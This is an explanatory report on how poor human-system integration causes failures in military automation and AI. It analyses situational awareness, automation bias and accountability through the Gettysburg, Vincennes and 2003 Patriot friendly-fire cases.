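# How poor human-system integration makes military AI fail: situational awareness, safety, effectiveness and accountability

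## What human-system integration means for military AI

Human-system integration (HSI) is the engineering and management work of designing a system together with the people who will operate, maintain and command it. A hypothetical air base buys software to spot small attack drones. The contract requires the software to label an approaching aircraft correctly within two seconds, and it does. A drone appears three kilometres away, flying at 30 metres per second, which gives the base 100 seconds to respond. The label "hostile" comes up in two seconds, at the bottom of a list of forty correctly labelled birds and friendly drones. The only operator on shift, who is also answering the radio, reads it 75 seconds later. She needs an officer's permission to switch on the jammer, but the officer is in another building, and the drone arrives before the officer answers the telephone.

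The algorithm met its specification, but nobody had specified the time between the drone's appearance and the jammer's start. That time depends on the list, the shift roster and the telephone as much as on the software. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) describes a similar gap in testing generally, where testers have concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected its integration with operators, which may also affect performance.

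### The definition and its seven domains

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, defines HSI in DoD Instruction 5000.95, which also sets procedures for the department's procurement programmes. The definition, reproduced on the department's *Human Systems Integration* page, describes HSI as a "systems engineering process and program management effort". It covers the analysis, design and assessment of requirements, concepts and resources in seven domains: human factors engineering, manpower, training, personnel, habitability, safety and occupational health, and force protection and survivability.

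HSI covers more than the design of screens and controls to suit human senses, bodies and minds, though people often take it to mean only that. *Human Systems Integration*, an article by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues in an online systems engineering reference work, warns that an organisation that makes this mistake may hand the whole job to an interface specialist with no standing among the other engineers. The article dates the broader approach to 1986, when the US Army began a programme called MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration). Until then, most projects had built the technology first and relied on training to make up for awkward design. The resulting equipment was hard to use and maintain, needed large crews and costly training, and carried a greater risk of catastrophic loss.

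At the imaginary air base, human factors engineers would start with the list, putting the most urgent aircraft at the top, next to the number of seconds before it arrives. Manpower is the number and mix of people a system needs, so the manpower decision is whether one operator can both watch the screen and answer the radio. In training, crews would practise on recordings of nights when the software was wrong, because they cannot practise disagreeing with it if every label is correct.

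Personnel concerns the aptitudes and experience those people must have. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the acting Army secretary issued guidance on 1 October 2026 that expands the service's career fields for unmanned systems and robotics. The guidance also calls for autonomous combat vehicles, resupply boats and breaching systems to be fielded faster, by fiscal year 2028. The Army therefore has to find and prepare people for this work while it is buying the equipment.

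The remaining domains get less attention in discussions of AI, perhaps because they seem routine. Safety and occupational health covers accidents and illness. An autonomous supply lorry, for example, needs a lock that stops it from driving off while a mechanic is underneath. Force protection and survivability concerns hostile action, and Schwartz and colleagues include in it design features that reduce the risk of detection and of fratricide, the unintended killing of one's own or allied forces. The radio link to a ground robot can reveal its controller's position, so designers may put the antenna well away from the crew. Habitability means living and working conditions such as lighting, noise, temperature and sleeping quarters. The computers that run a drone-detection model heat up a closed shelter, and an operator who reads alerts in that heat through a twelve-hour night will presumably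 miss more of them.

A decision in one domain changes what the others have to supply. If the base saves a salary by keeping one operator on at night, the display must do more of the sorting and the operator needs more training and better rest. An official who controls only the staffing budget will see the saving but not these added demands. The purpose of HSI is to consider them together, and the Department of War states its goal as the best total system performance at the lowest total cost of ownership. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of an air-defence radar, where the measure of success is the probability of a positive detection. That probability depends on both the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify the target.

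Different armed forces divide the field differently. The British Ministry of Defence calls it Human Factors Integration, and its standard includes a social and organisational domain, where the problem of the officer in the other building would most naturally fit.

### What the person does in three kinds of system

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower categories. Part of the confusion is between autonomy and AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one way engineers may achieve it. For HSI, it is more useful to sort military systems by the work they leave to the person, which gives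 three kinds.

A decision support system sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, software may search surveillance images and rank possible targets. The analyst's job is to compare each recommendation with other evidence, then accept or reject it. Whether she really decides depends on the time and evidence she has. If she has twenty seconds for each item and sees only a score, her approval is close to a formality. The Pentagon's current work includes such tools. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects for a report of 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the projects included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve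 tactical decisions.

With automated weapons and sensors, such as an air-defence battery or a ship's gun that can track and fire by itself in some modes, the crew makes most of the decisions beforehand. They choose the mode, the area and the kinds of target, then watch and intervene if something looks wrong. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted it, described the most autonomous kind as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". People still choose the place, the period and the class of targets for such a weapon, but its software picks out the particular aircraft or vehicle.

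Autonomous vehicles travel and carry out tasks without a driver or pilot. A person assigns the mission, supervises the vehicle, often while watching several others, and takes over when it meets a situation beyond its programming. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the novel challenge as "removing or greatly reducing involvement of human operators". This reduction applies to operators, but people are still needed to plan the route, repair the vehicle and recover it when it gets stuck.

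One armed drone can belong to all three kinds within an hour. It flies itself to an area, recommends a target to its crew and, if they have enabled that mode, attacks without further approval. The crew's job changes with each function, sometimes at the press of one button. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) accordingly applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed platforms with a crew aboard. According to the department's summary, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and systems must be shown to perform under realistic conditions.

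Those rules are under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". According to Senator Gallego's office, the Pentagon has 90 days to make the update. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

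### Three levels of situational awareness

Human judgement over a weapon is of little use if the person has a wrong picture of events. The usual account of that picture comes from human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who published it in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes situational awareness as perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, understanding their meaning and projecting their likely future status.

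In a hypothetical example, a missile battery is stationed near a friendly airfield. An aircraft is 60 kilometres away, approaching at 900 kilometres an hour and losing height. It does not respond to identification friend or foe (IFF), the equipment that electronically queries an aircraft to establish that it is friendly. An operator who has noticed all of this has reached the level of perception.

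Comprehension requires her to work out what the silence means. Neither an enemy aircraft nor a friendly one with a broken transponder would answer, so silence alone does not show which this is. She checks the flight schedule, finds that a friendly jet is due back about now, and sees that the descent fits an approach to the runway. Projection requires her to predict what the aircraft will do next. If it is the returning jet, it should turn towards the airfield within two minutes. At 15 kilometres a minute, the aircraft will then be 30 kilometres away. If it is still heading for the battery at that point, her explanation is probably wrong and she has two minutes left.

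The levels can fail separately. An operator may read every number correctly but misunderstand what the numbers mean, or may understand the situation as it was a minute ago but fail to predict what will happen next. Software can also supply one level while weakening another. A screen that shows the single word "hostile" interprets the data for the operator, but if the designer has moved the altitude and flight schedule to a second page, she no longer sees the facts she could have used to dispute that interpretation.

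### Cause, responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the battery fires and the aircraft turns out to be the returning jet. The broken transponder, the label on the screen, the layout of the display and the operator's key press are among the causes of the pilot's death. Being a cause does not imply blame, since even a corroded connector can cause a death.

Only people can be responsible, and "responsible" has two common senses. In the sense of duty, the technician was responsible for keeping the transponder working, and the operator for checking the schedule. In the moral sense, how much blame they deserve also depends on what they knew and could control. The operator had a few seconds and one word on the screen, so she knew little and had little control. She may have failed in her duty and still deserve only a small part of the blame.

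Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it. The battery commander may have to explain a decision even if she didn't touch the controls, because that duty comes with command. Legal liability is narrower. A court or another authority applies a rule of law and imposes a punishment or orders compensation. Each rule has its own conditions, which may include intent or negligence. A government could compensate the pilot's family even if no prosecutor could convict anyone.

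Official language tends not to distinguish these ideas. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That responsibility is a duty, but whether it would be fair to blame the people who hold it depends on the time, information and controls that designers give them. Under the policies in the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, military uses of AI must be accountable within a responsible human chain of command, but accountability is not a testing function. Testers describe a system's risks and limits, and leaders then decide how to use it. This division seems reasonable, provided the testers have examined the operator's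 part of the task as closely as the algorithm.

Another worry is that decision-makers under pressure may defer ethical and legal responsibility to a system that appears objective. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) call this "moral outsourcing" in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*. Their paper synthesises earlier research across several fields and includes no new experiment on soldiers, so it gives a reason to look for the behaviour but does not estimate how common it is.

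### Why accidents with older automation still count

Much of the best evidence on these problems comes from missile batteries, ship controls and other automation that follows explicit rules written by programmers. This evidence remains relevant to AI because the operator's task depends mainly on what the machine does and displays. A person who must watch an automatic weapon for hours and stop it within seconds faces much the same difficulty whether its software follows handwritten rules or uses a trained neural network. The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined autonomous weapons without mentioning machine learning, and its list of causes of failure, reproduced by FAS, included human-machine interaction failures alongside malfunctions and coding errors.

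Older accidents cannot show how often modern systems will fail, and they may make the operator's problem look easier than it now is. In machine learning, a model forms its own procedure from many examples, with correction for wrong outputs, instead of following one written by developers. The Department of Defense expects this to change how its testers must work.

Errors become harder to predict when a system uses machine learning. Engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and that spoken conversation over a link degrades sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine-learning models, no theory gives equivalent thresholds. Very small changes in the input can produce very different outputs, and the weak spots may be scattered across the whole range of conditions instead of at its edges. Standard test plans sample some conditions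 and assume smooth behaviour between them, so they tend to make these models look more predictable than they are. The Department therefore wants average and worst-case performance measured separately.

Crews can guard against a system's errors more easily when they can predict them. For example, two hypothetical drone detectors are each right 95 per cent of the time. One makes all its errors in heavy rain, so its operators soon learn to check with binoculars when it rains. The other's errors follow no pattern that a person can see, so its operators cannot tell when to be careful.

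An AI system's behaviour can also change after the crew has got used to it. Any software changes with updates, but developers tend to revise AI systems quickly, and some models go on learning during operation. An operator's experience of last year's version may then mislead her about this year's. Monitoring after deployment is the obvious safeguard, and the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Yet KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once they were in use. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

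The outputs are also hard to explain. An investigator can read a handwritten rule and find the line that produced a wrong label, but a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no straightforward meaning in terms of what the camera saw. Some techniques can sometimes reveal why a model gave a particular output, but more explanation does not always help the person at the screen. Ahmed and colleagues cite research, much of it from medicine, in which detailed explanations overloaded busy users and pushed them towards automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it. Developers can also write a "model card", a short document that records a model's intended uses and known shortcomings. A crew can absorb it before a shift, but it omits weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

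## How operators lose an accurate picture of events

An operator in a warship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs its weapons, sees aircraft only as symbols on a screen. Suppose a friendly jet is returning to an aircraft carrier. The ship's radar picks up echoes from the jet, and software joins successive echoes into a track, a numbered record of one moving object's position, height and speed. A person or a program then labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown, partly by checking for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. The operator reads the symbol and the figures beside it and reports them over a voice circuit. The captain, who may be listening to several circuits at once, forms a belief about what is out there from these reports.

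Something different can go wrong at each step. The radar may not be covering that part of the sky. The label may be wrong. The software may change the track's number without alerting the people who were using the old one. The operator may read the jet's distance as its height. A sailor who knows that the jet is friendly may say so on a circuit that nobody is listening to. Early mistakes are hard to correct later because each step passes on a conclusion without most of the evidence for it. The captain hears "missile inbound" without learning that the label rests on a missing IFF reply, or that the IFF equipment has been unreliable for weeks.

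### The Gettysburg shootdown, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea for cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed its target just after the two people aboard ejected. The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, tracking software and missiles, is older, rule-based automation with no machine learning. A year later the Navy released a redacted investigation, from which Marine Corps Times took a timeline in Zulu time (Greenwich time), in which the incident falls on 21 December.

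The cruiser Gettysburg was the air-defence command ship for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's group, but it had reached the Red Sea only on 18 December. At about 5 p.m. on 21 December, the group launched strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen. The cruiser's officers had not helped plan them. Investigators found that members of the watch team did not understand the strikes' timing, the likely threats or how the jets would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

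From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the Gettysburg had no Link 16, the radio network over which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and received reports of more drones in the air, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

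As the defending jets headed back to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage while the ship's helicopter landed. The IFF system malfunctioned, and the E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft watching the same airspace, also had a radar fault. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. The watch team believed that all friendly aircraft were aboard the carrier, so when two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

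The crew fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first brought down a Super Hornet, and the second passed about 100 feet from another, whose pilot had switched on his afterburners to outrun it. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who supervises the fight for the group's admiral, could have ordered a ceasefire, but investigators found that he did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had left the ship within about the first minute, so a ceasefire after that would have come too late to help the two jets. It could still have protected the third aircraft and anyone else coming in to land.

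### Equipment, interface, training and fatigue

The three-hour Link 16 outage is the most conspicuous equipment failure, but it ended more than two hours before the launches and cannot by itself explain the "unknown" labels. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' account of a longer decline, with repeated losses of the link over several days and intermittent IFF faults. IFF data on the screens went stale, and replies in Mode 5, an encrypted form that only friendly aircraft can give, sometimes did not appear. IFF data also failed to match the tracks from a separate network that pools radar measurements from several ships. Another fault affected the Link 16 messages in which each aircraft reports its identity and position. The ship therefore had trouble with both Link 16 and IFF, its main automatic means of recognising friendly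 aircraft.

The equipment faults caused more harm because the operators did not know about them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch was unaware of the IFF malfunction. This was partly because the handover between shifts failed and partly because the faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command. It also points to a problem with the interface. "Unknown" is the correct label for an aircraft that does not reply to a working IFF system, but the operators saw the same label when their own system was at fault, so it gave them no reason to check which had happened.

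Training had left the crew poorly prepared to notice the mistake by other means. The Gettysburg spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that the group had no time to find out what did not work and try something else. A team that had watched this air wing land night after night would probably have recognised the pattern of jets approaching their carrier.

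The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand the situation. Business Insider's account, which Ubirata Online republished, reports that tiredness may have contributed. Neither article gives hours of sleep or compares the crew with others, so fatigue is a plausible factor, but the size of its effect is unknown.

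These causes affected all three levels of situational awareness. Reduced radar coverage and missing IFF replies damaged perception, because information that would have identified the jets did not reach the screens. The failure of comprehension was more serious. The team wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft was on deck, and it followed logically from this belief that any contact in the air was something else, so an "unknown" contact became a suspected missile. The team also misunderstood the state of its own equipment, with investigators describing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Projection then failed with little chance of recovery, since a jet returning to land and a missile attacking the ships both come towards the group. The captain had lost track of events, and the investigators concluded that his team was unable to help him regain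 an accurate picture.

Someone could still have corrected him by voice. The investigators report that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the investigation's release and relied on unnamed sources, so the details remain unconfirmed. By his account, an operator aboard the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the combat system. He also writes that a woman on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough for anyone to take notice. If he is right, at least two people identified the jet correctly without the captain learning of it.

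### The Vincennes and the false reports of descent

The Gettysburg's crew lacked information that working equipment would have supplied. On 3 July 1988, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, had accurate information on the screen but reported the opposite. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

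*Machine Failing*, an article on how software development contributes to military accidents, summarises the Fogarty report, the official inquiry. The inquiry found that Aegis had supplied correct data, including altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them, which looked like an attack. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar screen.

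The Aegis display on the Vincennes gave an aircraft's altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. An operator who read 9,000 feet, turned to another track, then looked back half a minute later and read 9,600 had to remember the first figure and subtract to know that the aircraft was climbing. Operators had to make such comparisons in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for a rate-of-change indicator, to the point of screaming at his boss, but the display that went to sea did not have one. One explanation for the false reports that the aircraft was descending is that crew members mistook its distance, which was shrinking as it approached, for its altitude.

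Another explanation is that the crew asked about a track number that no longer belonged to the airliner. The Vincennes was tracking the airliner as 4474, while another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131. The Aegis software may have identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept the second number. It then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked for an update on 4474, thinking it was still the airliner, the answer would have described the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

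This sequence comes from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which *Machine Failing* treats as possible but unproven. If the reconstruction is correct, every piece of data was accurate and the operators' question was reasonable, but the question and the answer concerned different aircraft. A simple remedy would have been to alert everyone using track 4474 that its number had changed.

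The Navy and Congress attributed the error largely to a psychological effect called "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously discard or reinterpret evidence that does not fit the event they expect. Later studies have argued that too much information and awkward displays explain the reports of a descent better. The two explanations are compatible. A crew that expects an attack is more likely to read an ambiguous figure as a descent, and a clear arrow beside the altitude would give expectation much less influence on the reading. According to the inquiry's findings, situational awareness first failed at the level of perception, where operators misread a number or received the wrong one. Their comprehension and projection then followed logically from the belief that the aircraft was descending.

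### When a display hides the state of its own inputs

An aircraft may fail to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal because its pilot is hostile, its transponder is broken, or the operator's own IFF equipment is faulty. How much a missing reply should worry the operator depends on how well that equipment is working.

In an invented example, 1,000 aircraft approach a ship over many nights, 900 of them friendly and 100 hostile. When IFF works well, 98 per cent of the friendly aircraft answer and none of the hostile ones do. That leaves 118 silent aircraft, of which 100 are hostile, so a silent aircraft has an 85 per cent chance of being hostile. If a fault aboard the ship hides half of the friendly aircraft's replies, 559 aircraft appear silent. Only 100 of those are hostile, so the chance falls to 18 per cent.

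The operator sees the same blank space in both cases, so if she does not know about the fault, she will treat a silent aircraft as a probable enemy even though more than four in five silent aircraft are friendly. More practice at reading the screen would not help her, because she has reasoned correctly from what she knows. She needs to know whether the equipment is working.

Stale data can also mislead operators. When a radio link fails, a system can keep displaying the last position it received, and a symbol that is three minutes old looks just like one that arrived a second ago. In those three minutes, a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour travels 45 kilometres. Showing the age of each report, or fading the symbol as it gets older, would help the crew judge how far to trust it.

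For IFF, the display could show when the system last received a reply from an aircraft the crew already knew to be friendly, such as a cruiser's own helicopter. If the helicopter is hovering beside the ship and has not answered for ten minutes, the crew has good reason to suspect that the system is missing replies from other aircraft too. This check would catch a complete failure more reliably than intermittent faults like the Gettysburg's, because the system might have received the helicopter's reply but missed the jet's.

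A ship's officers can also be unaware of faults that engineers ashore have known about for years. Eyer writes that the Navy delivered the Gettysburg's software with known defects that could delay IFF, Link 16 and electronic-warfare messages, and that nobody told the ship. This claim is unconfirmed, but a Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF problem extended beyond cruisers and existed "across the board", and that the service was paying to correct it.

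A machine-learning classifier would not remove this difficulty. If IFF replies are one of its inputs, a missing reply will push its answer towards "hostile" even when the cause is broken equipment, unless its developers have trained it on such cases and given it a way to recognise them. The operator might then see only "hostile, 91 per cent", without the blank IFF field that could have led her to question the classification.

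### How more data can make the picture worse

Adding another source of information can help when an IFF reply is missing, provided the new source fails for different reasons from the old one. Two sensors that depend on the same faulty program will stop reporting together, and a crew that counts them separately will think it has two pieces of evidence when it has one. According to Eyer, this happened aboard the Gettysburg, where three kinds of identity message got stuck in the same part of Aegis.

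More sources also create more tracks, and a person or the software must decide which tracks are the same object. An aircraft seen by two ships begins as two tracks. If the software fails to merge them, the crew sees a second aircraft that does not exist. If it merges them, it has to discard one of the two track numbers, which someone may still be using, as may have happened with track 4474. The US Army had a similar problem with its Patriot air-defence radars in Iraq in 2003. When several radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false tracks of ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing* links these false tracks to the loss of an American F/A-18C.

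Additional data also takes time to read. An operator who follows twenty tracks and spends three seconds on each returns to the first after a minute. With forty tracks, she returns after two minutes. The added tracks may include an important one, but she now checks each track half as often. Extra voice circuits have the same drawback, since a person can listen properly to only one conversation at a time. The warning lights and age markers described above also compete for attention, so designers have to decide which faults should interrupt the operator and which can wait in a list.

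### The case that training and command were to blame

The Navy's published summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes different causes of the Gettysburg's error: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people did not speak up firmly enough when a colleague was making a mistake. It mentions no equipment fault. The full investigation calls the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

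Two good arguments support this view. Investigators found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", and that several pieces of data showed that the jets were friendly. Other crews also evidently coped with imperfect equipment. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the sustained fighting, and the Navy found the IFF problem across the fleet, yet Business Insider describes the Gettysburg shootdown as the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea battle. The comparison is rough, because few of those crews can have faced the same combination of a watch change, a helicopter landing and two failing identification systems.

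The finding of "sufficient information", however, concerns people across the whole strike group. Information that a staff officer elsewhere holds helps a captain only if it reaches him in time, which depends on displays and circuits as well as people. The investigators recognised this connection. In criticising the captain, they list the deficient IFF and Link 16 equipment alongside the watch teams' poor proficiency, and conclude that he had the ability to understand and mitigate both. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that the captain had failed to assess the total risk from the two together.

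A well-practised crew that had passed on the IFF fault at the watch change would probably have held fire, even with the same faulty equipment. Working IFF would probably also have saved the jets despite the crew's poor preparation, since, according to Eyer, the cruiser's missile system will not fire at a target that has given a positive Mode 5 reply. Either improvement might have been enough, so the failure of training does not make the equipment failure secondary. An admiral who needs to prevent a repeat quickly should start with training and handovers, because they can change faster than software. Training is also part of HSI, so a finding that the crew was unprepared for its equipment is a finding about integration.

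The training explanation is less convincing for the Vincennes. Its operators did have little experience of using Aegis under stress, and a Newsweek investigation reported that one tactical officer disliked computers and stuck paper notes to his screen. *Machine Failing* argues that even an excellent crew could have struggled with that display. The article aims to show that software development causes accidents, which could bias this judgment. But without a trend indicator, every operator has to subtract readings mentally, and practice can only make that faster.

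### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on the third day of the 2026 war with Iran, while Kuwaiti forces were intercepting Iranian drones. Everyone aboard ejected safely. US Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a preliminary investigation then found that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had apparently fired three missiles by mistake. Kuwait opened its own inquiry.

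Later reporting agrees that this was friendly fire. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites unnamed sources, and *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites US Congressional Research Service data that list all three jets as friendly-fire losses. None of these accounts establishes what the Kuwaiti pilot saw on his displays, whether the American jets answered an IFF query or what ground controllers told him. Until investigators answer those questions, the losses are not evidence for or against any of the mechanisms in the two naval cases.

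## How people come to trust automation too much or too little

The Gettysburg's screens labelled the returning jets only "unknown", and the crew inferred what they were. In March 2003, an American missile crew's computer in Kuwait went further and classified an approaching object as an enemy missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing two British airmen.

Crews have to place some trust in a computer that calculates a missile's path, because nobody can do it by hand in the time available. They need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system more in the conditions where it is reliable and less where it is not.

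### How reliance drifts away from reliability

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, the operator of the drone detector at the imaginary air base might jam a drone because the software labels it "hostile", even though the flight schedule beside her lists a friendly one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software has given no alert, as when the operator hears a motor overhead but does nothing.

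Time pressure encourages both errors, and so does automation with a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Complacency is a drop in attention after a long period without trouble. Air-defence crews may keep watch for weeks, but *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army research report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), cites studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it.

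Loss of skill takes longer. Operators who rarely do a task by hand become slower to notice that something is abnormal and to step in, and eventually forget how to do the task. The first crews of an automated system often trained on a manual one, so the problem may stay hidden until new crews replace them.

Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people ignore or switch off a system that would have helped them, usually because of repeated false alarms. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon review of the 1991 Gulf War, counted at least 60 false alarms of missile attack, in addition to the false targets that Patriot air-defence batteries detected. Trust recovers slowly after a failure, according to research that Hawley and colleagues cite. When faults follow a pattern, trust recovers once operators understand the pattern and can allow for it.

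Psychologists call the rejection of reliable software "algorithm aversion". The Vincennes is a doubtful example, though Kahn and colleagues cite it as one. Aegis supplied the right altitudes, but crew members apparently misread them or received figures for another aircraft, rather than deciding not to believe the computer.

### The loss of the Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based missile system with its own radar, and its software follows rules that programmers wrote. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

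Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so would threaten the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

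The inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles in use around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence at anything the software classified as an anti-radiation missile.

Both the jet and the battery had IFF problems. The jet's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen did not know about the fault, so they did not use the procedure for returning without IFF. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler check that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a complete power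 failure would presumably have stopped the jet's IFF from replying in either mode.

The crew also had little other information to judge by. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

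The British inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more accurate, unless the two figures measure different intervals. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

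US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is therefore hard to describe as automation bias in the individual operators, who had little evidence against the system's label. The excessive trust was mainly built into the criteria, training and engagement rules that others had given them.

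### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April, this precaution failed near Karbala in Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the software was in automatic mode, so his order had the effect of an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

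Central Command's summary describes the mistake differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, but a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements may be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation.

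The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then trusted the system too little. It barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

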